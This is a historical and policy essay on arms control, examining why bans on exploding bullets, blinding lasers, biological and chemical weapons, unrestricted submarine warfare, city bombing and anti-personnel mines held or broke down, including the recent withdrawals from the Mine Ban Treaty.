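In 1863 Russian engineers developed a small exploding bullet for attacking ammunition wagons, and by 1867 they had altered it to explode inside a human body as well. Tsar Alexander II then called a conference. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 the parties agreed not to use explosive or incendiary projectiles lighter than 400 grams in wars among themselves. Nineteen states eventually joined.

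An army that gave up exploding bullets lost almost no advantage against infantry, because an ordinary bullet already put a soldier out of action and the explosion only made his wound worse. The ban applied only to projectiles below a weight limit, so armies could keep their artillery shells. Watts also mentions speculation that Russia feared an arms race in the new bullets because it could not afford one.

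The declaration broke down where ordinary bullets were a poor substitute for exploding ones. An ordinary bullet can pass through an aircraft without bringing it down, and by the early 1920s draft rules for air warfare allowed explosive bullets by and against aircraft. Several states later fielded exploding 12.7-millimetre rounds for use against lightly armoured vehicles. These weigh far less than 400 grams, but those states argued that the ban did not cover ammunition meant for equipment. Watts thinks the safest conclusion is that the surviving rule for states in general prohibits rounds designed or used to explode on contact with a person. This fits premise 2 closely, because the ban lasted only for use against people, where ordinary bullets were a good substitute.

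In 1980, states agreed to ban weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of a bullet that leaves glass in the body. Glass disables a soldier no better than metal does, but surgeons have trouble finding it, so an army that gives it up loses only the ability to make wounds harder to treat.

Blinding lasers took longer to ban. Sweden proposed a ban during the negotiations that led to the 1980 agreement, but other states rejected it, partly because they feared it would also restrict the lasers they used to measure distances and mark targets. The 1995 protocol avoids this problem by banning only lasers specifically designed to blind the naked eye permanently. The US Army was developing at least ten laser weapons at the time, but they seem to have been meant mainly for disabling optical equipment, which the protocol allows.

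A blinding laser needs a clear line of sight, so a soldier who can aim one can usually shoot the target instead. Watts concludes that the laser could only reach targets that other weapons could already reach. Studies predicted that it would also have a devastating effect on morale, and in 1995 a Chinese company was already advertising a portable laser that could injure eyes, but no army had built its plans around such a weapon.

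All three bans are consistent with the modest conclusion, but they are a weak test of it because no government has ever had to choose between obeying one of them and losing a war.

### Biological weapons

The United States spent more than 25 years developing biological weapons before President Richard Nixon gave them up on 25 November 1969. He had ordered a review earlier that year, and officials and scientists gave several reasons for renouncing the weapons.

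One reason the United States gave up biological weapons was that germs are hard to use in battle. An infected soldier can fight for days before he falls ill, and wind and sunlight make the effects difficult to predict. Another reason was that the United States already had nuclear weapons, which could deter a biological attack. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said privately that he would respond to a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, also warned that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

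Meselson's warning makes sense only if biological weapons can work. In trials over the Pacific in the 1960s, American scientists infected caged monkeys many kilometres downwind of an aircraft. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some offensive capability, but the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, saw little military value in it. The United States gave up a weapon that could probably have killed huge numbers of people, because it had another weapon for the same purpose and did not want others to copy this one.

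The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, and 171 states had joined by 2015. It has no inspections. Watts notes that compliance is hard to check because the same skills and equipment are used for weapons, vaccines and ordinary medical research.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme. From the mid-1970s, Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise, did much of the work. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992.

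The Soviet Union kept its biological weapons program even though it also had thousands of nuclear weapons, which by the American reasoning should have made germs just as dispensable. Historians disagree about why. Some defectors said their superiors thought the American renunciation was a trick. Military planners seem to have wanted agents for attacking cities and rear areas in a war that had already gone nuclear, and leading biologists wanted money for genetics, which Soviet science had neglected. Nuclear warheads were a poor substitute for these purposes, or no substitute at all.

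Watts is inconsistent about how useful biological weapons are. In his history of the ban, he says they give an attacker significant advantages, including surprise and the difficulty of defending against them. Yet he attributes the bans on both biological weapons and gas to their doubtful effectiveness. Both descriptions may be fair, depending on how the weapons are used. Germs are nearly useless for stopping a tank attack, but Japan used them against Chinese towns in the Second World War, and Watts cites an estimate of as many as 500,000 casualties. That figure is hard to check because epidemics were common in wartime China.

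Restraint failed in the Soviet biological weapons programme even though a substitute seemed to exist. Secrecy probably explains this better than need, since cheating was easy to hide and nobody could inspect the laboratories. The promise not to use biological weapons held up better, as there is no proof that the Soviet Union ever used its new agents in war.

### Whether gas adds anything

Armies have used chemical weapons far more often than biological ones, so there is better evidence of what they can do. In the First World War the combatants fired as many as 66 million gas shells and released more than 124,000 tons of chemical agents, which affected over a million soldiers. Gas did not break the stalemate in the trenches. Historians often estimate that it killed around 90,000 soldiers, or roughly one in a hundred of those who died.

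Bret Devereaux, a military historian, thinks these weapons were banned because modern armies had no use for them. His blog essay, ACOUP's *Collections* (2020), compares gas with high explosive, which an army would usually fire instead. No protective clothing will stop a one-ton bomb, but a gas mask costs about $270 and a protective suit about $200, together less than a soldier's rifle. A rich army can therefore spend a few hundred dollars a soldier and make an enemy's expensive gas stockpile almost useless.

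Killing many people in the open also takes a great deal of gas. In 1995 members of a Japanese cult released about five litres of sarin, a nerve agent, in the crowded Tokyo subway, injuring about a thousand people but killing only around a dozen. An army attacking soldiers spread over a battlefield would need tons of sarin, and most nerve agents are expensive and don't keep well. Mustard gas is cheaper and lasts longer in storage, but it stays on the ground and hinders the army that fired it.

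According to Devereaux, the best armies now fight using what the political scientist Stephen Biddle calls the "modern system", in which small units hide, move quickly and go around strong defences. Contaminated ground slows this kind of attack. Weaker armies, which lack the training or equipment for it, tend to dig in, so gas can be useful when they fight each other, especially if the other side has no masks.

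Devereaux's most persuasive evidence is which weapons governments have given up. The United States, Russia, China and India refuse to join the treaties against land mines and cluster munitions, but all four joined the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which requires members to destroy their stocks. Russia announced in 2017 that it had finished, and the United States finished in 2023. Devereaux infers that these governments expect to need mines but not gas.

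The First World War supports him less clearly. Gas killed only about 2 per cent of the Americans it injured, but it caused more than a quarter of American casualties, and a soldier does not have to die to be out of the battle. Protecting soldiers from gas can also impair them. In a later experiment that Watts cites, soldiers who spent seven hours in protective clothing in the heat made 17 to 23 per cent more mental errors. And the generals kept asking for more gas. According to BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, an American radio segment, gas shells made up 40 per cent of artillery shells by the end of the war, by some estimates. That figure seems high, but armies would hardly have fired so much gas if they had thought explosive shells were always better.

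Gas was therefore useful in trench warfare, as Devereaux would accept. He adds that armies then found a better way to fight, with tanks and small groups of infantry who slipped between strongpoints. If he is right, the substitute for gas was a new set of tactics, which appeared at about the same time as the ban.

### How a ban can make a weapon less useful

Richard Price, a political scientist, thinks this partly reverses cause and effect. In *Norms and Deterrence*, he and Tannenwald accept that armies were unprepared for gas warfare in 1939 and that this is one reason they did not use it. But they argue that the armies were unprepared because legal and moral opposition to gas had kept it from becoming a standard weapon.

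This could happen in ordinary ways. In the BackStory segment, Price describes how American officers asked for money for gas warfare. President Roosevelt believed the country was not supposed to use gas, so they did not get the money and then felt unable to start a gas war. An army in this position trains fewer specialists, designs fewer shells and leaves gas out of its war plans. When a commander asks whether gas would help, his staff can truthfully say no. By then the army has also spent twenty years improving its bombers and tanks, so the alternatives look better.

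The ban owed a good deal to luck. Delegates accepted the 1899 promise on gas shells largely because they thought it unimportant. The wording that NDU Press (2020) quotes covered only "projectiles", and Germany's first big gas attack, at Ypres in April 1915, released chlorine from cylinders. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon and restricting only its use against cities. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, pushed through a complete ban anyway. The other delegates agreed because they thought they were repeating an old promise that had mattered little.

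That treaty never came into force, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which still applies. Chemical companies that wanted tariffs and army gas departments that wanted budgets had exaggerated what gas would do in the next war. This frightened the public and unintentionally strengthened the demand for a ban. Price and Tannenwald use this history to argue that armies did not give up gas simply because it was ineffective. Military staffs had judged it useful on many occasions.

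Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, gives a different reason for the neglect of gas. He thinks each armed service has a settled idea of how to win wars and resists weapons that do not fit it. The British Army disliked gas because it complicated the traditional battlefield and brought civilian chemists into military affairs, and army officers tended to look down on technical specialists. The Royal Air Force could have dropped gas but did not want to carry less high explosive. German officers wanted fast attacks and found that gas slowed them down.

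Legro tests this on accidents involving gas, which an army that wanted a gas war could have used as an excuse to start one. In 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jaslo used mustard gas and killed several Germans. The German command assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using it as propaganda. In December 1943, in the Italian port of Bari, German bombs hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. Many sailors and civilians died. The Allies tried to keep the incident secret, then prepared a statement repeating their promise not to use gas first.

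In the same war, an accidental German air raid on London helped start a bombing campaign against cities. Legro thinks the difference was that the Royal Air Force believed in bombing and neither army believed in gas. He also notes that the British chiefs of staff refused to accept evidence that Japan was using gas in China, even in 1944, when India was no longer in danger.

These accounts are hard to separate entirely. Legro says that gas did not suit the German way of fighting, which is much the same reason Devereaux gives. But some of Legro's evidence is about prejudice. The Royal Air Force would not give up explosives for gas even though its bombing was not working as intended, so its preference was not based only on results.

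The Cold War is a test of Price's argument, because the preparation he says was missing earlier did take place. The United States and the Soviet Union made tens of thousands of tons of nerve agents and trained troops to use them. Devereaux finds that after forty years neither had found a good use for them against the other. American planners treated gas mainly as a way to answer a gas attack, and Soviet planners gave it a smaller role over time. If gas had been of little use only because states neglected it, all this spending should have made it useful, so Price's mechanism explains rather little about 1989, though it explains a good deal about 1939.

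If a ban comes early enough, it may limit how useful a weapon becomes, because armies may never learn what the weapon can do or build anything that depends on it. The substitutes argument usually treats that usefulness as fixed before anyone tries to ban the weapon. The CFC treaty made restraint easier by bringing better substitutes to market, while the gas treaties may have made it easier by keeping the banned weapon from improving. In both cases, someone judging the technology years later would conclude that it had been easy to give up.

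### Gas in the Second World War

The argument is easiest to test in cases where an army had gas, was in serious trouble and might have gained from using it.

German chemists discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, in 1936 and sarin soon afterwards. Nerve agents stop the body from switching off signals to the muscles, so the victim suffocates. Germany made about 12,000 tons of tabun during the Second World War but never used nerve agents in battle, even though the Allies had nothing like them.

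Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, gives several reasons why Germany did not use gas. Many of the newest agents were not ready for delivery when the war began, Germany was short of raw materials, its conventional forces were winning without gas, and its military leaders feared Allied retaliation. During the early victories, conventional weapons were clearly a substitute for gas. By 1944 they were failing everywhere, so having a substitute no longer explains Germany's restraint. The American general Omar Bradley later wrote that even a little persistent gas on Omaha Beach could have defeated the Allied landing there.

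Fear of retaliation best explains why Germany did not use gas in the later years of the war. Allied bombers could reach any German city and could have dropped mustard gas instead of explosives. In 1943 the industrial chemist Otto Ambros wrongly told Hitler that the Allies could probably make nerve agents too. Legro describes how, even in the last months, German forces used scarce transport to move their chemical stocks away from the front so that the Allies would have no excuse to start a gas war. When an accident at a depot contaminated the countryside in April 1945, officers wanted to tell the Allies where the stocks were. Hitler refused to let them, but he did not use the weapons either.

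Treaties probably helped prevent the use of gas in battle in the Second World War, but mostly indirectly. The Geneva Protocol alone is unlikely to have restrained Hitler, who broke almost every other promise he made. But the Treaty of Versailles had forbidden Germany to make gas, which may be part of the reason its newest agents were not ready in 1939. A simple ban on all gas also meant that each side could expect the other to retaliate against the first violation.

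Britain came closer to breaking the rule. It had joined the Geneva Protocol and confirmed its promise at the start of the war. In June 1940, Britain had just left most of its army's heavy weapons at Dunkirk and expected an invasion. General John Dill, the head of the army, proposed spraying mustard gas on German troops as they landed, even if Germany had not used gas first. He withdrew the proposal after some of his own staff objected that Britain would lose its moral advantage. Churchill took it up anyway, and the air force prepared aircraft to spray the beaches.

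This is what premise 2 predicts. Britain began planning to use gas when it lost the weapons it would normally have relied on, and neither the treaty nor fear of German gas stopped the plans. Nobody can know whether Churchill would have given the order, because the invasion never came. The plans also fit Price's argument, since Britain had very little mustard gas that summer after years of neglecting it.

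By July 1944 Britain had plenty of poison gas, and German flying bombs were falling on London. Churchill asked his chiefs of staff for a hard-headed study of using gas against Germany, and they advised against it. According to Legro, they did not want gas to replace explosives and incendiaries, which they trusted. Britain now had alternatives to gas, and it kept its promise not to use gas first.

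The war in the Pacific is harder for Devereaux to explain. Japanese soldiers defended islands from caves and tunnels, where explosives often could not reach them. Price and Tannenwald say that gas would have been enormously effective there and that the United States had no reason to fear retaliation. The United States had not ratified the Geneva Protocol, though Roosevelt had promised in 1943 not to use gas first. By 1945 the country had made well over 100,000 tons of chemical agents, so it was no longer unprepared.

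American troops used flamethrowers instead of gas. Legro remarks that it was strange for the Allies to accept burning soldiers alive in caves when some Allies considered gassing them illegitimate. The flamethrower was a dangerous substitute because the soldier carrying it had to get close to the enemy. American commanders therefore accepted higher casualties than they might have had with gas.

*Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024) analyses a 1944 survey of American enlisted men in Hawaii, which it treats as a hard test of the idea that gas was taboo. Up to 91 per cent supported using gas against Japan in some circumstances, which suggests that few soldiers thought it unthinkable. But 67 per cent wanted to use it only in retaliation, while 24 per cent would have used it first. Most had apparently accepted Roosevelt's rule of no first use, even against an enemy they hated.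 Soldiers who had experienced tear gas in training were less willing to use chemical weapons.

In May 1945 General George Marshall suggested using gas on the last Japanese strongholds. The atomic bomb and the Japanese surrender came before anyone had to decide.

### Iraq against Iran

Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, expecting a quick victory. When the offensive failed, Iraq had to hold a long front against Iranian infantry who attacked in large waves. It began using mustard gas on a large scale in 1983 and nerve agents in 1984, and by 1988 it was using gas to prepare for its own attacks. These weapons injured tens of thousands of Iranians.

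Iraq had bought more tanks, guns and aircraft than Iran could get. Devereaux argues that its army lacked the skill to use them well, so it used gas where a better army would have used artillery and manoeuvre. The Iranians were also poorly protected, and some of their units did not have enough rifles, let alone masks. An army may therefore have no substitute for a weapon even when a more skilled army with the same equipment would.

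Iran had almost no gas of its own, and the rest of the world did little. Iraq had accepted the Geneva Protocol in 1931, but this seems mainly to have led it to lie about using gas. It did not admit doing so until the last year of the war, and even then it said it supported the general rule and was only defending its territory. Although the rule did little to protect the Iranians, Price and Tannenwald see Iraq's response as a sign that the rule had become stronger since 1915, when Germany argued openly that gas was no crueller than shells.

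In 1991 an American-led coalition was destroying Iraq's army far faster than Iran ever had. Iraq still had chemical weapons and needed them much more than it had against Iran, but it did not use them against the coalition. It had reason to fear nuclear retaliation and the overthrow of its government, and the coalition's troops were well protected against gas. The contrast with the Iran war suggests that the expected retaliation and the enemy's protective equipment mattered more to this government than how badly it lacked alternatives.

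Other wars show a similar pattern.

| War | Lethal gas used in battle? | Could the other side reply with gas? |
|---|---|---|
| Italy against Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Yes | No |
| Japan against China, from 1937 | Yes | No |
| Germany against Britain and the United States, 1939–45 | No | Yes |
| United States against Japan, 1941–45 | No | Barely |
| United States in Korea, 1950–53 | No | No |
| Egypt in Yemen, 1963–67 | Yes | No |
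| United States in Vietnam, 1965–73 | No, but it used tear gas | No |
| Iraq against Iran, 1980–88 | Yes | Barely |
| Iraq against the coalition, 1991 | No | Yes |
| Syria against rebels, 2012–19 | Yes | No |

In every war in the table where an army used lethal gas, the other side had little or no ability to retaliate. The journalist Zach Dorfman writes in Carnegie Council's *The Living Legacy of WWI* (2018) that the weaker people were, the more likely another state was to use gas on them. But the United States did not use lethal gas in Korea or Vietnam, even though neither enemy could have retaliated with it, so deterrence can't explain those cases. They fit Devereaux's view, because the United States had overwhelming firepower, but they also fit Price's view that Americans had come to think of gas as something they did not use.

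Price and Tannenwald note that this rule did not protect everyone equally. Italy justified its use of gas by saying that Ethiopia was not a civilized nation. Many Europeans concluded that they could infer little from the use of gas in a colonial war about what industrial states would do to each other.

### Syria and the move to chlorine

Syria's government used chemical weapons during the civil war that began in 2011, mostly against people in besieged towns. It was short of reliable troops and modern bombs. Devereaux points out that its aircraft were dropping barrels filled with explosives and scrap metal, which would have been primitive in the 1940s. Gas was therefore much more useful to Syria's army than it would be to an army with guided missiles. It can sink into cellars where people shelter from explosives, and the rebels could not retaliate with gas of their own.

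In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people, perhaps more than a thousand. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia then helped arrange a deal under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

That autumn, Price (2013) argued that the attack in Syria was strengthening the taboo against chemical weapons, since both sides denied using gas and Syria had joined the treaty. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* reports that many commentators agreed, although the threatened strikes never happened, the Security Council could not agree on how to assign blame, and few of those responsible were likely to face trial. The claim that the taboo is strong is rather difficult to disprove if condemnation, denial and inaction all count as evidence for it.

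After the deal, Syrian forces went on attacking, mostly with chlorine, which the deal had not taken away because industry needs it to purify water. Chlorine kills far fewer people than sarin. Syrian forces had also kept or remade some sarin, and in April 2017 they killed around 90 people with it at Khan Shaykhun. The government still wanted to use gas, but the treaty made it rely mostly on a less lethal one. Chlorine let the government evade the control, but it was a poor enough substitute for sarin that the control still saved lives.

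### Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is the recent case that most challenges the claim that capable armies have no use for chemical weapons. In May 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and tear gas as weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use tear gas but forbids it as a method of warfare. The OPCW, which enforces the convention, tested samples that Ukraine had collected near the front and reported in November 2024 that they contained CS, a common tear gas. It confirmed CS in further samples in February and June 2025. Its teams did not say which side had used it, and Russia denies using it.

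In July 2025, Dutch and German intelligence agencies said that Russian use of chemical agents, including chloropicrin, had become widespread. By then, Ukraine had counted about 9,000 incidents and linked at least three deaths directly to chemical agents.

The small number of deaths understates how useful the gas was. Soldiers typically describe a drone dropping a gas grenade into a trench or dugout, which forces the men out to where explosives can kill them. American troops used tear gas similarly in Vietnamese tunnels. Russia had other weapons, including far more shells and bombs than Ukraine for much of the war. But explosives are not very good at getting people out of a hole, and a cheap grenade that does so makes the explosives more effective. Devereaux's comparison of a ton of gas with a ton of high explosive leaves out this combined use.

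Ukraine has no chemical arsenal and depends on Western governments that would object if it built one, so Russia had little reason to fear chemical retaliation. The Chemical Weapons Convention has not kept chemicals out of the war, but it may have affected which ones Russia chose. Tear gas is easy to obtain and deny, whereas a nerve agent would leave evidence that even friendly governments could hardly ignore, and Russia had declared its old stocks destroyed. As of mid-2025, neither the OPCW nor Western agencies had reported nerve agents or mustard gas at the front, after more than three years of trench warfare in which both armies were desperate to break through.

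## Limits on weapons that broke under threat

The powers that did not use their gas weapons in the Second World War had also promised to restrain their submarines and bombers. They broke the promises on submarines within weeks and those on bombers within about a year. In both cases, governments came to think they had few other ways of hurting the enemy.

### Submarines and merchant ships

Navies attack merchant ships to cut off an enemy's supplies. By long custom, a warship had to stop a merchant ship and search it, and could sink it only after taking the crew to safety. A cruiser could follow these rules with little difficulty because its guns could destroy any merchant ship that resisted.

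The London Naval Treaty of 1930 applied the same rule to submarines. *Emerging Technologies and LOAC Signaling* (Jensen, 2015), an article on new weapons and the law of armed conflict (LOAC), quotes the text. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship until it had put the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted. Lifeboats counted as safe only if the weather was good enough and land or another vessel was near. In 1936 the powers restated the rule in a separate protocol. About forty states, including Germany, eventually joined it.

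A submarine that obeyed this rule lost most of its value. Its main protection is staying unseen, but it has to surface to give a warning. On the surface, a merchant ship can sink it by ramming it or with a single gun. It also has no room for the crew of the ship it sinks.

This problem had already appeared in the First World War. Scharre and Lamberth describe how German submarines at first warned ships and let their crews get off. But Britain had begun arming its merchant ships in 1913, and it told their captains to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. In February 1915, after Britain had closed the North Sea, Germany declared that it would sink ships around the British Isles without warning. That May a submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people, 128 of them American. Germany restricted its attacks again after American protests. It dropped the restrictions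 in January 1917, when its admirals expected to starve Britain out, and the United States entered the war in April.

Germany had few alternatives to submarines in 1917. Its surface fleet could not get past the British one, so only submarines could reach Britain's supply ships in large numbers. Germany had limited its submarine attacks to keep the United States out of the war, and it dropped those limits once it thought it could win before American troops mattered.

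Britain asked the Washington conference of 1921–22 to ban submarines. Its delegate, Lord Balfour, predicted that any navy allowed to keep them would use them against merchant ships under the stress of war. France and others refused, arguing that the problem was how Germany had used submarines, not the weapon itself. This roughly fits premise 2. Britain had a huge surface fleet and could blockade an enemy without submarines, whereas France had no other affordable way to threaten a stronger navy. But Britain also depended on imported food and had nearly lost the First World War to submarines, so it would probably have wanted the ban even without a substitute.

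On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, Hitler ordered German submarines to follow the rule. Britain again armed its merchant ships, which now had radios and could call in warships if they received a warning. Within weeks Germany allowed its submarines to attack without warning any ship that used its radio when stopped or sailed without lights near Britain. Scharre and Lamberth think that ships that did this had made themselves combatants. More exceptions followed until little of the rule was left.

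The United States abandoned the rules on submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, when the navy ordered its forces to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare". The order came too early to be a response to Japanese submarine attacks on American shipping. In 1915 the American government had told Germany that submarines could not attack commerce without violating fairness and humanity. But Japan had crippled the navy's battleships, and submarines were among the few American vessels that could reach Japanese shipping. At Nuremberg after the war, the judges did not base Admiral Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of the submarine rules, partly because the American navy had fought the same way.

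Jensen concludes from this history that governments should not rush to ban new weapons, because the existing principles of war were enough to guide states in using submarines. But he also says both sides almost completely disregarded the protocol once the war began. About 30,000 British merchant sailors died in that war, so the principles seem to have prevented little.

Scharre and Lamberth argue instead that the rule failed because states could not comply with it in practice. This is true only if states were determined to attack merchant ships. A captain could always obey by leaving merchant ships alone, and Scharre and Lamberth themselves mention the option of a rule limiting submarines to attacking warships. Compliance was so hard because it would have deprived Germany of its only effective means of cutting off British supplies, so the difficulty was largely the lack of a substitute.

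### Bombing cities

Delegates at The Hague in 1899 first considered a permanent ban on bombing from the air, but settled on five years so that governments could see what the technology would become. The declaration covered explosives dropped from balloons "or other similar new methods". Governments gave up little by agreeing to it, because balloons mostly went where the wind took them.

In 1907 the second Hague conference renewed the ban until the end of a third conference, but Germany, France and Russia did not sign. By then France and Germany had steerable airships. The third conference never met because of the First World War. The ban did not apply in that war because it bound its parties only in wars among themselves. A separate rule from 1907 forbade attacks on undefended towns by any means.

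In August 1914 a German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège and killed nine civilians. Germany later carried out 51 airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids on Britain, which killed about 1,400 people and did little military damage. But the raids terrified Londoners, and this led airmen to overestimate what bombing could achieve. Hugh Trenchard, the head of the Royal Air Force, claimed, apparently without evidence, that bombing's effect on morale was twenty times its material effect.

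Governments tried to agree on limits between the wars. A draft code of 1923, which no state formally adopted, would have allowed bombing only of military targets, with a looser standard near the front. In 1938 the League of Nations unanimously condemned the deliberate bombing of civilians. When war broke out the next year, President Roosevelt asked the European powers not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. Their restraint then broke down in stages:

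- **September 1939:** Germany bombed Warsaw and argued that the city was not "undefended". Poland could barely retaliate.
- **September 1939 to May 1940:** Germany and Britain avoided bombing each other's cities. Hitler told his air force not to provoke an air war with Britain.
- **May 1940:** German bombers killed about 1,000 people in Rotterdam, which Allied newspapers reported as 30,000. Britain began bombing oil, rail and industrial targets in German cities, but its aim was so poor that it hit the cities more or less at random.
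- **August 1940:** German crews lost their way at night and bombed central London. Britain bombed Berlin, and Hitler ordered mass raids on British cities.
- **February 1942:** Britain told its bombers to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers.

Scharre and Lamberth attribute the breakdown mainly to accident, miscalculation and anger. The rule on bombing was also less clear than the ban on gas. A government could keep its gas in depots, but a lost bomber crew could hit an illegal target by mistake.

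Britain kept bombing cities for nearly five years because it had little else to attack Germany with. The accidental bombing of London explains the escalation in the summer of 1940, but not the years of bombing that followed. In July 1940, more than a month before the accident, Churchill wrote that a devastating attack on Germany by heavy bombers was the only sure way he could see to defeat Hitler. France had fallen, and Britain had no army on the continent that could defeat Germany. In 1941 a British study of night raids found that only about one in three crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. Flying by day meant ruinous losses, so Britain could either bomb whole cities or largely stop bombing Germany.

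Britain's reason for bombing cities was still partly mistaken, because the raids killed hundreds of thousands of Germans without breaking civilian morale. People may give up a restraint because they believe a weapon can do something that nothing else can, even if the weapon can't do it either. Premise 2 depends on what people believe about their alternatives, and frightened governments with an expensive bomber force judge those alternatives poorly.

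### Anti-personnel mines

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or comes close. The Congressional Research Service's *Landmines*, a briefing for American legislators, says armies lay these mines to protect their troops from an advance or to steer the enemy into fields of fire. A mine is cheap and needs no operator, which appeals to a small army with a long border. But either a soldier or a child can set it off, and it may stay dangerous for decades.

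In 1980 states agreed on rules to protect civilians from mines, such as marking or fencing minefields near towns. Many armies ignored the rules, and some used mines to hurt civilians deliberately. Campaigners then pushed for a complete ban. Only 14 states supported one in 1995, but 122 signed the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997. Russia, China and the United States did not join.

In 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) helped the campaign against anti-personnel mines by questioning whether they were useful. Its study *Anti-Personnel Landmines* examined wars since 1940 and concluded that mines had little or no effect on the outcome of hostilities. Patrick Blagden, a British brigadier who had worked in combat engineering and weapons research, wrote most of it. Senior commanders from several countries unanimously endorsed the conclusions at a meeting in Geneva. In 2004 ten officers,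 including some from Ukraine and the United States, reviewed the study. According to the ICRC's *Anti-personnel landmines, Friend or Foe?*, they went further and said that using anti-personnel mines could never be justified.

These judgements carry some weight because soldiers made them, but the ICRC wanted a ban and chose whom to invite. The study also set a high standard, because very few weapons have changed the outcome of a war on their own. A mine that delays an attack for a day may be worth having even if the war would have ended the same way.

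States that joined the treaty could still do a minefield's job in several ways. The treaty permits mines that vehicles set off, and because it defines an anti-personnel mine as one that its victim sets off, a soldier may still fire an explosive charge when he sees the enemy coming. Finland joined in 2012 after years of planning to replace its mines with other weapons and sensors, and it destroyed about a million of them. The United States developed a system called Spider, in which an operator decides whether to fire. Many members probably expected to need no replacement. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that after the Cold War, states may have felt they were giving up weapons they weren't using.

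Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed this expectation. In March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They said the military threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown, and their armed forces needed the freedom to use new weapons. In April, Finland announced that it also intended to leave.

All five governments cited regional security (Los Angeles Times, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, 2026), but they stressed somewhat different things. Poland wanted mines as an option for East Shield, its fortifications along the borders with Belarus and the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. Latvian politicians said their army should be free to use every possible means of defence if attacked, and Lithuanian politicians objected to limits that Russia did not share. Finland's prime minister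 said there was no immediate military threat, but that leaving the treaty would let the country prepare in more ways. Estonia's defence minister spoke of solidarity with the region and said his country had no plans to make, store or use the mines.

A withdrawal takes effect six months after a state submits it. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) gives the submission dates. The plans in the table come from the *Landmine Monitor*, the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, as summarized in Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) and The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

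| State | Submitted withdrawal | Left the treaty | Plans reported by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Not among the states said to be seeking mines |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Intends to develop or acquire mines |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Intends to develop or acquire mines |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | To start producing one million mines in 2028 |
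| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | To acquire almost 15 million mines from Polish manufacturers |

Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) quotes the *Monitor* as saying that Poland could begin producing mines as early as the end of 2026. Polish officials have also raised the possibility of laying mines along the border and exporting them to allies. None of the five is among the states that Human Rights Watch reports have used mines recently.

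Ukraine is also a member, but it couldn't leave this way. Under the treaty, a state that is at war when the six months run out remains bound until the war ends. The drafters evidently wanted to stop states from leaving when they would most like to use mines. But the rule also gives a state that fears war a reason to leave while it is still at peace, as the five did.

Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty for the duration of the war, citing Russia's extensive use of mines. Human Rights Watch says that the treaty allows no such suspension and that Ukraine is still fully bound. According to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Landminen* (2026), Ukraine says it has to lay mines to stop Russian advances, but the other members rejected its request to pause its membership. Ukraine has breached the treaty openly. It asked for and received American anti-personnel mines in late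 2024, and has since made and used its own, including 3D-printed mines and mines dropped by drones.

Lloyd Austin, the American defence secretary, explained the decision to send anti-personnel mines by saying that Russian forces were now leading their attacks with soldiers on foot and that Ukraine needed something to slow them down. Anti-vehicle mines don't stop soldiers on foot, and Ukraine had too few soldiers to guard the whole front. Dense Russian minefields had helped to stop Ukraine's offensive in 2023, although they contained many anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows.

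Humanitarian organizations reply that the threat is real but does not make the mines more useful. In *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare?*, ICRC weapons specialists Tollefsen and Evans argue that new technology and the way armies now fight have made them much less relevant. A drone can watch a field and attack whoever crosses it, and its operator can see who that is. The campaign also points to the casualties. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 84 per cent of them civilians. The states leaving the treaty did not cause most of these casualties. About half were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined.

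Drones weaken the case for mines but don't eliminate it. Drones need operators, batteries and a radio link the enemy can jam, and bad weather can ground them. Both armies in Ukraine have huge numbers of drones and still lay mines, often by drone. This suggests their commanders see the two weapons as complements, at least for now.

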